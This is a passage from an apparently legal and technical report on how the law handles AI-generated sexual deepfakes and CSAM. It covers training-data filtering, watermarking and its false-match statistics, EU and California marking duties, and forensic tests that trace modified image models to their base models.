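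Applying Learned Hand's formula requires this missing figure. In the earlier invented example, a $20 million filter had to prevent 10% of the harm to be worthwhile. The experiments make it plausible that a filter would prevent that much among people who use a model without modifying it, but doubtful that it would among customers of nudify services.

Developers can also release a model in stages, offering it first on their own servers and publishing the weights later. This is one of the few ways they can learn from real misuse and improve the safeguards while they still control the model. Staged release costs a university group far more, relative to its budget, than a large company.

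### Other models and marginal risk

If an abuser can simply use another model, it seems pointless to make one developer filter its data. A careful version of this objection asks how much a release adds to the harm that people could already do. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, called this the "marginal risk" of a model and proposed six steps for assessing it:

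1. Identify the threat, including who would carry it out and how.
2. Describe the risk that exists without open models.
3. Describe the existing defences.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk.
5. Ask how easily society could defend itself against the addition.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

Kapoor and colleagues used the steps to review seven studies of different kinds of misuse and found six of the analyses incomplete. Intimate images were one of the clearer cases, because a fine-tuned open model let unskilled people make sexual pictures of a chosen person. They concluded that open models posed a considerable marginal risk here and that plausible defences seemed hard to put in place. This conclusion is more convincing because several of them worked for organisations that publish or host open models, including Meta and Hugging Face, and the paper as a whole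 defends open release.

They also thought it was infeasible to stop such models from spreading, since many could already run on a phone or laptop. Even if future models had robust safeguards, people would keep misusing the old ones. But they thought a crackdown on models tailored to make intimate images was both feasible and warranted, which supports acting against fine-tuners and hosts.

If a court applied the framework to developers and looked only at added harm, it would be more lenient with a company that released an unfiltered model today than with one that did so in 2022, even though today's company has less excuse because it has had much better warning of the abuse. In August 2022, the alternatives to Stable Diffusion were manual editing, cruder software and closed services such as DALL-E 2, so an unfiltered release added a great deal of potential for harm. A similar release today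 would add much less, because people still have version 1 on their computers.

That problem is smaller if the new model can do something the old ones cannot. Kamachee and colleagues argue that video generators are now at the stage image generators had reached in 2022, with a few open models dominating sexual use. A filter on one of the first convincing open video models could prevent harm that no older model can cause. They add that early releases influence later ones, because communities form around the first good model and other developers copy its data. For example, the original LAION-5B remained in wide use until the cleaned version appeared, and people still use models trained on the original.

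Deciding whether to release a model means considering the benefits as well as the added harm. Kapoor and colleagues say that their framework does not weigh the benefits of openness or the drawbacks of keeping a model closed. Open models let a hospital work with confidential records on its own machines, let researchers study a model that its owner would otherwise alter or withdraw, and give more people the power to decide what a model may draw. A filter on sexual images would remove only the last of these benefits.

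### What filtering costs lawful users

Some users of version 2 objected to that loss. A moderator of Unstable Diffusion, a group that makes sexual images with AI, told The Decoder, "An artist's brush is not blocked from drawing anything". The group planned to raise money for models without restrictions. A filter can therefore push some users towards developers who take fewer precautions, although most of these people wanted lawful pictures.

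Mostaque replied that critics could train the sexual content back in, which is the weakness that Creţu and colleagues measured. If a hobbyist can easily undo a filter to make lawful erotic art, a determined abuser can easily undo it too. A method that resisted retraining would protect Helen better, but it would also restrict the hobbyist more.

Kamachee and colleagues do not propose banning open models or sexual images between consenting adults, but they accept that a model needs the same or nearly the same abilities to make consensual and abusive images. A developer cannot filter for consent, because a training picture of a nude adult teaches the model much the same thing whether or not the adult agreed to its use. Unless someone further along the chain checks consent, the developer has to allow both kinds of image or neither.

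The choice is easier for CSAM, because a developer can follow the advice to separate children from sexual content by removing either one from the training data. Stability removed the sexual pictures for version 2. Removing the pictures of children instead would leave adult sexual content in the model, so it would not help victims like Helen.

### What developers disclose

Companies seldom publish enough for a victim or regulator to learn which precautions they took. Kamachee and colleagues examined the English-language reports and licences of ten popular families of open video models and wrote to all ten developers. Only the developers of CogVideoX replied. They said briefly that they had filtered sexual data and tested for sexual output, but did not explain how.

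| Precaution | Families for which the developer mentioned it |
|---|---|
| Filtering sexual training data | 2, one of them only in the email |
| Training the model to resist harmful changes | 0 |
| Testing for sexual output | 2, one of them only in the email |
| Testing after harmful retraining | 0 |
| Releasing the model in stages | 0 |
| Licence term against intimate images without consent | 5 |

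The most common precaution was a licence term. Under the German analysis described earlier, such a term might even count against a provider that took no other precaution.

A company may have filtered its training data without saying so, partly because disclosure invites criticism that silent competitors avoid. Casper and colleagues found a similar pattern in 16 widely used open models, most of them language models. None of the developers mentioned training their model to resist tampering, and only OpenAI reported testing its model, gpt-oss, after deliberately retraining it to be harmful.

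Some laws now give developers a reason to document their safeguards. Arkansas's Act 827 of 2025, one of the few statutes aimed directly at developers, lets the state's attorney general sue the developer of an image generator used to make deepfakes if the developer lacked reasonable safeguards. The act does not define what is reasonable for a company that gives its weights away, but a licence term alone should not be enough when affordable precautions exist. Courts will have trouble judging those precautions if companies keep no public record of which ones they tried and how well they worked.

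### The legal obstacle to testing

Developers may have a better excuse for part of this silence. Adversarial tests are routine for other dangers, but a company that wanted to prove its model could not make CSAM would have to try to make some, which is a crime.

Section 111 of the UK's Crime and Policing Act 2026 creates a "technology testing defence", under which the government can authorise approved organisations to test whether an AI system can produce CSAM or intimate images of adults made without consent. According to Mai and colleagues, several of whom work at the UK's AI Security Institute, the government is still implementing the defence, and the United States has no equivalent. Until it does so, even British developers have no clear way to test lawfully.

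Researchers therefore rely on substitutes like the child wearing glasses. Mai and colleagues warn that the results may not carry over to real abuse. A model may represent abusive content differently from the harmless substitute, and offenders may adapt models in ways that researchers do not imitate, so a filter could work better or worse in practice than in the laboratory. Mai and colleagues suggest that authorised organisations repeat such experiments on real material once the defence is available.

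The legal obstacle to testing is smaller for images of adults. Mai and colleagues cite a study in which 70% of 155 face-swap services put faces onto nude images when asked. A developer can usually test lawfully whether its model draws realistic nudes of invented or consenting adults, and whether it does so again after someone retrains it. None of the ten video developers reported testing for this after retraining.

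## Can a watermark show which model made an image?

A developer that filtered its training data may want to show that another company's model made Helen's picture, while Helen may want to show that the developer's model did. Looking at the picture can't settle this, but some AI systems mark the pictures they make. They either attach a label to the file or add a watermark, a hidden signal in the picture itself that a detector can match to the system that made it.

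### How systems mark pictures

Many companies attach labels to pictures that follow a standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group. The software that makes the picture writes a short statement, which may include the program's name and the time. It then calculates a hash, a number that changes if anyone alters the picture, and signs the statement and the hash with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can check who signed the label and whether the picture has changed since. The label is strong evidence while it is attached, but many websites and messaging apps remove it from uploaded pictures. Helen's friend forwarded the picture from a group chat, so it probably has no label.

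Google's SynthID puts a signal into the pixels instead. After the model finishes a picture, a second program changes the pixel values very slightly, in a pattern people cannot see. A detector trained together with that program looks for the pattern. The signal remains when somebody copies the picture into a new file.

Other methods mark the picture while the model is making it. Tree-Ring, which academic researchers published in 2023, plants a ring-shaped pattern in the random noise from which an image model starts. The model then turns the noise into a picture as usual. To check a picture, the detector runs the process backwards to estimate the starting noise and looks for the rings.

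Stable Signature, also from 2023, changes the model itself. Most open image models work on a compressed version of the picture and use a component called the decoder to expand it into pixels. *Secure and Robust Watermarking for AI-generated Images* (2025), a survey, describes how the inventors of Stable Signature retrained only the decoder. They used an extractor, a program that reads a string of bits from any picture, and trained the decoder until the extractor read the same chosen string, known as the key, from all the decoder's pictures.

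| Mark | Where it enters | Does it come with downloaded weights? |
|---|---|---|
| C2PA label | The finished file | No |
| SynthID | The finished pixels | No |
| Tree-Ring | The starting noise | No |
| Stable Signature | The decoder's weights | Yes |

The first three depend on software outside the model. Casper and colleagues point out that people who run an open-weight model themselves can easily disable tools that the developer ships with it. A developer that wants its watermark to stay with the model therefore has to build it into the weights.

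The hobbyist's adapter would probably not affect a watermark built into the decoder. Adapters trained on a person's face usually change the part of the model that removes noise, which runs before the decoder. So if the developer had used Stable Signature, a sexual image made with the adapter would normally carry the developer's key.

### The chance of a false match

A detector rarely recovers every bit correctly, because editing damages some of them. It therefore reports a match when enough bits agree with the key. Suppose the key has 48 bits and the detector requires at least 41 to agree. In an unmarked picture, each bit should agree by luck half the time, like a coin toss, so the chance of a false match is

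p = [C(48,41) + C(48,42) + … + C(48,48)] / 2⁴⁸ ≈ 3.1 × 10⁻⁷

where C(48,k) is the number of ways to choose which k bits agree. Of the roughly 281 trillion possible strings, about 88 million are close enough to the key to count as a match. That is one in 3.2 million.

The chance rises when investigators compare a picture with many keys. If a developer gave 1,000 business customers a key each, an unmarked picture would match at least one of them with probability

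1 − (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 1,000 × p ≈ 3.1 × 10⁻⁴

About 310 in a million unmarked pictures would falsely match a customer. The developer could require more bits to agree, but it would then miss more of the pictures its customers did make. In the last column of the table, each bit is assumed to have a 90% chance of being right after editing.

| Bits that must agree | False match with one key | False matches in a million pictures, 1,000 keys | Edited, marked pictures found |
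|---|---|---|---|
| 38 | 3.1 × 10⁻⁵ | About 30,000 | 99% |
| 41 | 3.1 × 10⁻⁷ | About 310 | 90% |
| 44 | 7.6 × 10⁻¹⁰ | Fewer than one | 47% |

These numbers matter most when someone uses a match to accuse a named company. Suppose the police check a million web pictures against the 1,000 keys, using the 41-bit threshold, and 100 of the pictures really came from one of the customers. The detector would find about 90 of those and produce about 310 false matches. More than three-quarters of the accusations would be wrong, even though a false match is very unlikely in any single comparison.

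A match is stronger evidence if Helen already suspects a particular app for other reasons, such as a payment record, and the detector checks only that app's key. The chance of a false match is then one in 3.2 million, compared with about one in 3,200 if she had no suspect and the detector searched all 1,000 keys. A match from the wider search is still useful evidence, but an expert witness should tell the court how many keys the detector tried.

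The calculation also assumes that the bits extracted from an unmarked picture behave like independent coin tosses. Whether they do depends on the extractor, and a defendant could reasonably demand a test on ordinary photographs. At a false-match rate of 3.1 × 10⁻⁷, the tester would need about 32 million unmarked pictures to expect ten false matches.

### Whether marks survive editing and retraining

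People crop, compress and filter pictures for ordinary reasons, and some watermarks don't survive these changes well. *Watermarking Autoregressive Image Generation* (2025) tested a watermark for models that build an image piece by piece, much as a language model writes text. Changes to the pixel values or framing often made the basic version undetectable. Training the model further and adding a signal that helps the detector realign the picture made the watermark much more durable, although some changes to the framing still made it undetectable.

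Results also vary widely between methods. *A Watermark for Auto-Regressive Image Generation Models* (2025) applied several watermarks originally designed for text to an image model called Emu3, then faintly distorted the pictures. The most durable mark had a detection score of 0.95 out of 1 under the weakest distortion and 0.79 when the distortion was four times as strong. Another well-known mark fell from 0.68 to 0.19, and the least durable was almost undetectable even at the middle strength. A company could therefore truthfully advertise that it watermarks its pictures even if the mark can seldom be detected after a day on social media.

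*BitMark* (2025) reports that its watermark withstood a wide range of attempts to remove it. As with protections against harmful retraining, independent testers may find it weaker.

People can also fine-tune open-weight models, and Mai and colleagues describe the research on whether this removes image watermarks as mixed. One 2024 paper they cite calls Stable Signature "unstable" in its title. The result probably depends largely on which part of the model someone retrains. Training an adapter on a face may leave the watermarked component unchanged, whereas further training of the whole model will change it.

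The clearest recent numbers are for language models. Companies that run a language model themselves can add a mark as the model picks each word, but in an open-weight model the mark has to be in the weights. *OpenMarkX* (2025) introduced a way to train such a mark and measured how well it lasted, with the detector set to wrongly flag 5% of unmarked texts.

| Further training | New method detected | Best rival detected |
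|---|---|---|
| 300 steps | 70% | 48% |
| 1,500 steps | 37% | 23% |

The new method is clearly better, but it still missed nearly two-thirds of marked texts after 1,500 steps, a modest amount of training. False alarms are a more serious problem for anyone who wants to accuse somebody. The 5% false alarm rate is about 160,000 times higher than in the 48-bit example, and would wrongly flag 50,000 of every million unmarked texts. These figures may not apply to image models, whose marks work differently.

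A detector this weak could still help a regulator estimate how much a model contributes to abuse. If it finds 37% of marked items and wrongly flags 5% of the others, and if a share s of a large collection came from the model, it will flag

0.37s + 0.05(1 − s) = 0.05 + 0.32s

If the detector flagged 13% of the collection, the estimated share that came from the model would be 25%. The regulator would know roughly how many items came from the model, but not which ones. The estimate would be too low if many people had retrained the model further, because the detector would then find fewer than 37% of its outputs.

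### What a match proves

A convincing watermark match shows that a picture probably came from a system that uses a particular key. If the key is in the weights of a model that anyone can download, every copy has the same key. A match would then identify the base model and its developer, the company with the least direct connection to the man from the climbing gym. Helen would not learn who asked for the picture, who trained the adapter or who shared the result.

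That would still help her in court, because the developer could no longer suggest that the picture came from a rival's model. But it also discourages developers from marking their models, since a mark makes it easier to connect a company to a particular picture and sue it. This is a good reason to make marking compulsory, or at least to count it in a developer's favour when a court decides whether the company took reasonable care.

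A developer could learn more by giving each business customer a different key. The 2025 survey describes methods that let one model embed a different message for each user without separate retraining. A match would then point to the app's operator, but if the operator's copy of the model leaked, pictures that strangers made with it would point to the operator too.

Marks can also pass from one model to another. *BitMark* found that models trained or fine-tuned on marked images produced the same mark in their own output. The paper presents this as an advantage, because developers can recognise generated pictures and avoid training on too many of them. It is also a possible defence for someone accused because of a match. If a second company trained its model on pictures from the first company's model, a detector might attribute the second company's pictures to the first.

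A match also doesn't show that AI made the sexual part of the picture. If an editing tool marks every picture it changes, a real intimate photograph will carry the mark even if someone only replaced the background. The person in that photograph has suffered a different wrong from Helen's, and may need to show that the picture is genuine.

People can also remove or forge marks, so neither a match nor the absence of one is conclusive. A missing mark is especially weak evidence, because editing may have destroyed it or the model may never have added one, as is true of most open image models people already have. It cannot show that a picture is a real photograph. A missing mark can still help a company argue that a picture came from elsewhere, if the company runs its model only on its own servers and marks every picture. If its detector finds 90% of its own pictures after ordinary editing, a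 negative result is about a tenth as likely for a picture from its system as for one from elsewhere. An open-weight developer cannot rely on this reasoning, because it doesn't know what people did to the model after downloading it.

Developers can therefore use watermarks to track abusive images that circulate publicly but, as Mai and colleagues note, not to investigate what people make in private. The police can learn more from a watermarked image on a seized device because they also have the device.

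### The EU's marking duty

Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act requires providers of systems that generate images, sound, video or text to mark the output so that software can detect it as artificial. The marks must be "effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as this is technically feasible". The duty began on 2 August 2026. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the EU regulation that also banned nudify systems, gave providers of systems already on the market by that August date until 2 December, the day the ban took effect. According to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026), fines for failing to mark output can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, less than half the maximum for breaking the ban.

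The duty applies to systems rather than models, so the operator of an image app has to mark its pictures but a company that only publishes weights does not. The law firm William Fry reports that the European Commission's guidelines apply Article 50 fully to open-source systems but only encourage the developers of the underlying models to build in marks. An operator may rely on a mark the developer put into the model, though the law firm Stephenson Harwood notes that the operator must still show that it works.

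The duty doesn't cover someone who downloads a model and runs it at home, and the operators of nudify services are already breaking a more serious rule. It is therefore most useful when applied to general-purpose services that try to obey the law. If a customer used one of them to make a sexual picture of Helen, the mark could help her after the picture left the service.

The *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026) sets out how companies can comply with the Act. Signing is voluntary and adds no duties to those in the Act, according to the European Commission's web page of the same name. Companies that sign agree to mark pictures with both a digitally signed label and an invisible watermark, because no single technique yet meets all the legal requirements. They must test the marks against ordinary handling, such as compression,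 cropping and screenshots, and against deliberate tampering. They must also show "low error rates", but the code sets no number, so it does not settle how reliable a match has to be before someone relies on it.

The code is more lenient about models that people run themselves. It relaxes the rules on protecting the signing key when software runs on the user's own machine, since a key that comes with every download cannot stay secret. Companies must normally forbid customers from removing labels, but for open-source releases a note in the documentation is enough. The code encourages, but does not require, building a watermark into the model. Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026), a law firm's summary, reports that earlier drafts were stricter about marking at model level.

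The requirements for detectors matter more to someone in Helen's position. Each company that signs must offer a detector, usually free, and must open it to the public if the public may see the company's pictures. The company must delete an uploaded picture immediately after checking it, which is important when the picture is a sexual image of the person uploading it. On request, it must provide a signed record of the result, with the time and a hash of the picture, which Helen could give to the police or a court. Where technically feasible, the result must also show whether it is based on a label, a watermark or something else.

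At first she might have to try one company's detector after another. The companies have until 2 February 2027 to make their watermark detectors work together, for example by adding a public signal that shows which detector to use.

Even then, she might learn only which system produced the picture. The code requires the label to record that the content is AI-made, but only encourages companies to add their name, the system's name and the time. Keeping records of outputs is optional, and the code expressly creates no general commitment to monitor or keep prompts. This protects the privacy of innocent users, but a company can comply fully and still be unable to tell the police which customer ordered the picture.

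### California's rules for licences and hosts

California requires a more informative mark. The *California AI Transparency Act* (2024), known as SB 942, applies to companies whose generators are publicly accessible in the state and have more than a million monthly visitors or users. These companies must put a hidden disclosure in their images, video and audio, and offer a free detection tool. TechInformed reported in August 2026, when the Act took effect, that the disclosure must identify the provider, the system and version, and the time, and include a unique identifier, where this is feasible and reasonable. It must also be "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove", where feasible.

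The unique identifier could help Helen, because a company might be able to match it to an account. This only works if the company has kept the record linking the two.

Few nudify sites are large enough for the law to apply, since those ISD counted averaged about 220,000 visitors a month. An open-weight developer can argue that it has no monthly users, because people run the model without contacting the developer. The law may still apply to a large company that runs a popular service and licenses the same system to others.

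Such a company must require its licensees by contract to maintain the system's ability to add the disclosure. If it knows that a licensee has removed this ability, it must revoke the licence within 96 hours, and the licensee must stop using the system. A company that has sold its model to an identifiable app operator therefore has a clear duty to act when it knows of such a change.

The duty to revoke licences works poorly for open releases, because revoking someone's licence does not delete their copy of the model. Many open-source licences are also irrevocable, so a company covered by the Act that uses one may have to break either the licence or the law. The EU's code avoids this conflict by accepting a note in the documentation, but it does not require the developer to act when it learns that somebody has removed the marks.

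The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 853* (2025), or AB 853, extends the rules to other companies. Large online platforms will have to detect and disclose information about where AI-made content came from, according to AGORA's *California AB 853 (California AI Transparency Act)* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws. Penalties are $5,000 per violation. A platform can disclose only what is still in the file, so this duty will do little for pictures that have lost their marks.

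The ban on hosts knowingly offering generators that do not mark their output, which starts on 1 January 2027, could have larger effects, but its scope is unclear. The official summary refers to systems that do not place disclosures "pursuant to those provisions", and those provisions bind only companies with over a million monthly users. If the ban covers only those companies' systems, hosts could keep offering unmarked models from smaller developers. Otherwise, they would have to remove any image generator that does not mark its output, including many older open models that people use for lawful work but whose developers no longer maintain them.

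The word "knowingly" also favours hosts that do not check for unmarked models, unless courts decide that a host with a well-known unmarked model on its site must know about it. The adapter for Helen's face could probably stay online under either reading, because it is unlikely to count as a generative system by itself.

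## Can tests show where a modified model came from and what was added?

Sometimes investigators have the model as well as the picture, because the police seized a device or a host still has the file. A court could then ask which base model the modified one came from and whether the modification added the harmful ability. The court would need both answers to apply Hacker and Holweg's rule, for example, under which a developer is normally liable only for what its original model could already do.

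People who upload modified models often don't name the original. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) cites a finding that over 60% of the models on Hugging Face document no parent, and the host does not check the parents that are listed. The original is easier to identify for an adapter, because an adapter corrects particular grids of numbers in the original and has to match their dimensions. Africa, Heine and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting CSAM Text-to-Image LoRAs From Weights*, collected 63,288 image adapters from one large host and could identify the base model's family from the listing for 98% of them. But a family can include thousands of modified versions, some much more explicit than others.

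### Fingerprints in the weights

A developer can plant a fingerprint in a model before releasing it, for instance by training a language model to answer a secret, meaningless question with a chosen phrase. An unrelated model would almost never give that answer by chance. This does not help with the older models that abusers still use, because a developer cannot add a fingerprint to copies that people have already downloaded.

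Natural fingerprints need no preparation. Training usually starts from random numbers, so two models trained separately end up with very different weights even if they share a design, whereas fine-tuning usually moves the weights only a little. To compare two models, a researcher can write out the weights of each as a long list, u and v, and calculate

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

Cosine similarity is 1 if two lists of numbers point in the same direction and about 0 if they are unrelated. Bin Adil and Aamir compared a compressed copy of Mistral 7B, a language model, with the original and got 0.998. The copy scored 0.003 against an unrelated model of the same shape.

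Their tool combines this measure with three others. In a test on 13 language models whose makers had documented the parent, it picked the right parent every time and raised no false alarms in 107 comparisons between unrelated models. Even with no errors in 107 comparisons, the true false-positive rate could still be nearly 3%, and the uncertainty is larger than that suggests because the comparisons reused the same models. The tool also missed one descendant whose makers had altered its structure.

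Comparing weights cannot detect distillation, which means training a new model on another model's output, so *Training Leaves Traces* (2026) counts distilled models as unrelated to the original. A developer whose licence forbids distillation would need other evidence to prove a breach.

Many hobbyists also blend several models by averaging their weights. Bin Adil and Aamir's method can estimate the proportions if it is given a list of candidate parent models. For one language model whose creator had published the proportions as 36%, 34% and 30%, they estimated 37.1%, 34.7% and 29.1%. If a true parent is missing from the list, the method assigns its share to more distant ancestors. Even exact proportions would be a poor guide to fault, because a blend might be 90% a harmless model and 10% a model that somebody trained on abusive material.

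### Fingerprints in the output

If the model runs on an operator's server, investigators can see only its outputs. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) presents a test for this situation. The tester gives the suspect model and its claimed parent the same random prompts and counts how often both choose the same next word, then repeats this with control models, which are similar models that cannot be the parent.

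Suppose the suspect model's output matches the claimed parent's on 62% of 1,000 prompts and the closest control's on 48%. If the true rates were equal, a gap that large would occur by chance less than once in a billion tests. If the closest control matched on 60%, the gap would occur by chance about 18% of the time, and the test would not confirm the claim. The claimed parent has to pass this comparison against every control, and the test becomes stricter as the number of controls grows.

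On over 600 language models, the test had a precision of 90–95%, meaning 5 to 10 of every 100 models it identified as descendants were not, and a recall of 80–90%, meaning it missed 10 to 20 of every 100 descendants. That might be enough in a civil case with some supporting evidence, but a criminal court would need much more. Precision would also fall if investigators tested many models and only a few were descendants.

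The result depends heavily on which models serve as controls. Controls that are too unlike the claimed parent make the ordinary resemblance between models built for the same job look like descent. If some controls secretly come from the same parent, the test misses a real relationship. *Model Correlation Detection via Random Selection Probing* (2025) reports that another test occasionally gave false positives when it had no unrelated model as a reference.

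In July 2025 an anonymous group reported a correlation of 0.927 between weight patterns in a Huawei model and one of Alibaba's Qwen models. Huawei denied copying. According to Bin Adil and Aamir, people argued about the number for days until somebody compared it with the range for unrelated models, roughly 0.3 to 0.7.

Mai and colleagues describe early methods that used specially crafted inputs to provoke a telltale response from a model and its descendants. Later researchers found these methods unreliable and easy to evade, for both language and image models. *Attesting Model Lineage by Consisted Knowledge Evolution with Fine-Tuning Trajectory* (2026) reports that one earlier method could not properly distinguish models that were directly descended from one another from models that only had a similar design. The paper's own method achieved an AUROC of 0.990 on a family of Stable Diffusion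 2 models and 0.977 on Llama 3 language models. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen true case ranks above a randomly chosen false one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

Nikolić and colleagues did not test the method against people who know about it and try to hide the parent model, which the operator of a nudify service has reason to do.

### Tracing pictures to a family of image models

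Ha, Ding and colleagues apply a similar idea to image models in *Identifying Provenance of Generative Text-to-Image Models*. They send the suspect model detailed prompts and compare its pictures with those from several base models. They report high accuracy on seven widely used models and many fine-tuned versions, but the test works only if an investigator can use the suspect model.

*Fingerprints Run in the Family* (Chen, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that looks for the known base model closest to a given model, using only a set of pictures from that model. The method passes each picture through a network trained to distinguish real pictures from generated ones, then averages the network's internal values over the set. Averaging reduces the effect of what each picture shows and leaves traces of the generator.

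| Modified model | Sets of 16 pictures traced to the right base model |
|---|---|
| Light changes to, or blends with, Stable Diffusion models | 551 of 576 |
| Three faster versions of Flux and Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 205 of 216 |
| A version of Flux fine-tuned for portraits | 3 of 72 |
| Stable Diffusion models heavily fine-tuned for a visual style | 1 of 360 |

An adapter for Helen's face might leave the base model's fingerprint intact. When the team trained adapters on photographs and anime, the choice of base model explained 61% of the variation in the measurements, and style explained only 24%. But the portrait result is discouraging, and a heavily retrained explicit model would probably be even harder to trace.

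The method could also identify the wrong release. When the team replaced one component of a version 1 Stable Diffusion model, as hobbyists also do for ordinary reasons, the method attributed all 24 sets to version 2. Version 2 is the generation that Stability filtered, so this mistake would falsely indicate that the abuser had used a filtered model.

The method would normally protect developers from being wrongly linked to pictures made by models that only copy their published designs. Playground v2 has the same design as SDXL, but its makers trained it from scratch, and its fingerprint was about as far from SDXL's family as from the older Stable Diffusion families.

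Helen has only one picture, which is a serious problem. The score was 0.89 with eight pictures and 0.63 with one on the related task of recognising that pictures come from an unknown generator. The method also needs reference pictures that have gone through the same compression and resizing. Its false-alarm rate stayed within the 5% target with such pictures but rose to 35% with unprocessed ones. Nobody knows exactly how the group chat and several phones processed Helen's picture. Police with a seized device full of images have a better chance, as long as the images come from one model. Two stray pictures in a set of eight raised false alarms to about 26%.

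### Screening an adapter without making pictures

The legal and ethical obstacles described earlier often prevent researchers from running a model to see what a fine-tuner added, so they have looked for evidence inside the model.

*Evaluation without Generation* introduced Gaussian probing. The researchers attach the adapter to its base model and feed in random noise without a written prompt. They record the model's internal values at each step as it starts to remove the noise, but never turn the result into a picture. They average these values over many samples of noise and train a simple classifier to recognize which patterns come from which kind of adapter.

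Authorised organisations held the 126 CSAM adapters in the study, and the researchers never possessed them. The method identified all 126. It wrongly flagged under 1% of the harmless adapters for two base models and 4.2% of those for Flux. It also flagged 2–4% of the adapters made for adult sexual content, though some of those it flagged may have been trained on abuse material.

These are good results for a screening tool, but they do not prove what any one adapter is. If a host checked 100,000 adapters, 100 of which specialised in CSAM, a 4.2% false positive rate would mean flagging about 4,200 others along with the 100. The method caught all the CSAM adapters for Stable Diffusion 1.5, but there were only 18, so it could still miss as many as 15% in practice.

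The study also shows that a classifier can succeed for the wrong reason. One that used the raw weights had partly learned how people on Civitai usually train explicit adapters, rather than what the adapters do. When the researchers removed this superficial difference, its score fell from 0.92 to 0.83, while the score for Gaussian probing did not fall. A defendant's expert should ask whether a classifier has learned anything similar.

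Africa and colleagues, from the UK's AI Security Institute, examined only the adapter file. They multiplied its two thin grids to get the correction BA, then calculated the direction in which it pushes the model's internal numbers most strongly. This requires no image generation or expensive hardware. They trained a classifier on harmless adapters for faces of different apparent ages, as a lawful substitute for CSAM. It distinguished children, youths and adults with a score of 0.993.

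The team then ran the classifier on 627 adapters for unrelated subjects, such as birds and textures, and it made no confident mistakes. Simple changes to the files lowered the score to 0.97 at worst. For adapters built to hide what they had learned, the score was 0.83 overall but 0.96 for children. Two other evasion techniques worked moderately well, and the team withheld the details. The team has not tested the classifier on adapters that combine children with sexual content.

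Both methods test for a type of content. An adapter trained on photographs of Helen climbing has no sexual specialisation, so either method would be correct to classify it as harmless. Mai and colleagues consider it an open problem to detect from a model's internals that someone has specialised it in one particular person.

### Was this picture in the training data?

Membership inference tests whether a model learned from a particular image. An investigator adds noise to one of Helen's climbing photographs and measures the error when the adapted model tries to remove it:

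error = |noise added − noise estimated|²

The investigator repeats this many times, then does the same with similar photographs that Helen never published. If the errors are clearly smaller for the published photographs, the hobbyist probably trained the model on them.

This works better on adapters than on base models because adapters train on the same few pictures many times. If the hobbyist ran 2,000 training steps, each on one of 20 photographs, training would use each photograph about 100 times. The model would then start to memorise the pictures as well as learn her face, which is called overfitting. A base model trains on billions of pictures, most of them only a few times, so each leaves a much fainter trace. Mai and colleagues report that adapters for abusive images are often small and overfitted.

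Even so, they find that current methods do not consistently achieve the very low false-positive rates that a court would need. If a test wrongly matches 1% of images, police who compare an adapter with 10,000 known abuse images should expect about 100 false matches. Somebody also has to know which images to check. Helen is unusually well placed to do this because she knows which photographs she posted.

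A match would help Helen with a data protection claim against the hobbyist. It would not show that he meant anyone to make sexual pictures, since the photographs were ordinary. A prosecutor would have a much stronger case with evidence that he had trained the model on photographs of Helen and nude images together, but Mai and colleagues say no reliable test for that combination exists.

The file itself may contain more direct evidence. Africa and colleagues found that 21% of the adapters they collected contained a detailed training record, including details of the image dataset and captions. Another 45% recorded little more than the base model, the amount of training and one trigger word. Uploaders can falsify these records or delete them, so a missing record proves little.

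### Measuring what the fine-tuner added

Hacker and Holweg's comparison of the original and modified models tests what was added, but the result depends on how many images the laboratory generates. Suppose the original produces a realistic nude once in 1,000 attempts. A laboratory that makes 100 attempts has a 90% chance of seeing none and concluding that the fine-tuner added the ability. One that makes 10,000 attempts will almost certainly see several and may conclude that the developer's model already had it. Both would have reported their results accurately, so a court should ask how often each model produces such images, not just whether the original ever did. If the modified model produces a nude in 300 of 1,000 attempts, the fine-tuner has made it 300 times more likely, even though the original model already had the ability.

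The rates still do not show what he intended, because in the filtering experiment described earlier, further training on harmless pictures also raised unsafe output. An ability test would attribute that rise to whoever did the training, whereas a test for specialisation might correctly detect none.

Mai and colleagues discuss two other measures, propensity and uplift. Propensity is how readily a model produces abusive material compared with other content. Researchers have mostly adapted methods from psychological testing to measure it in language models, not image generators. Uplift is essentially the marginal risk described earlier, applied to a single tool. A randomised trial that gave the tool to only some volunteers would measure it best, but nobody can lawfully ask volunteers to make CSAM.

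### Harmless apart, harmful together

Each of these tests examines one model or one addition, but Helen's picture required both the base model and the adapter. Suppose the base model draws a convincing nude in 90% of attempts and the adapter draws a recognisable Helen in 70%. If the two abilities are independent, the combination produces a sexual picture of her in

0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63

or 63% of attempts. Mai and colleagues cite theoretical work in which combined abilities do multiply in roughly this way. Without the base model the rate is zero, and without the adapter it is also zero. Each component therefore seems responsible for the whole 63%, and the two contributions add up to 126%.

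The Shapley value is game theory's standard way to avoid this double counting. It averages how much each component adds across every order in which someone could assemble them. With two components that are both essential, each gets half, but the shares depend on what counts as a component.

| What the expert counts | Developer | Hobbyist | Someone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model and adapter | 1/2 | 1/2 | None |
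| Three essential parts of the base model, counted separately, and adapter | 3/4 | 1/4 | None |
| Base model, another company's equally good version of it, and adapter | 1/6 | 2/3 | 1/6 |

The picture is the same in every row, but the developer's share rises if an expert treats the text encoder, the part that removes noise and the decoder as separate parts, and falls if somebody else has released a substitute. No experiment can settle which row is right, because the choice is about how to assign responsibility. A court might reasonably prefer to ask what each party knew and could have prevented.

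According to Mai and colleagues, research on combined abilities has examined base models alone, so it is unclear how to measure each part's contribution when a base model and several adapters are used together. Test results also vary with the wording of the request. Investigators might be able to show that five files on a seized device can together make abusive images, but they have no established way to rank the files by importance.

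### Specialisation as evidence of intent

Much of the research agenda that Mai and colleagues published in November 2026 concerns the gap between what the new offences require and what the available tests can show. The laws in England and Texas depend on a tool's purpose, but a laboratory can at best measure what a model does and how far somebody has specialised it. No prosecution under these laws in England or the United States has shown how much specialisation is enough.

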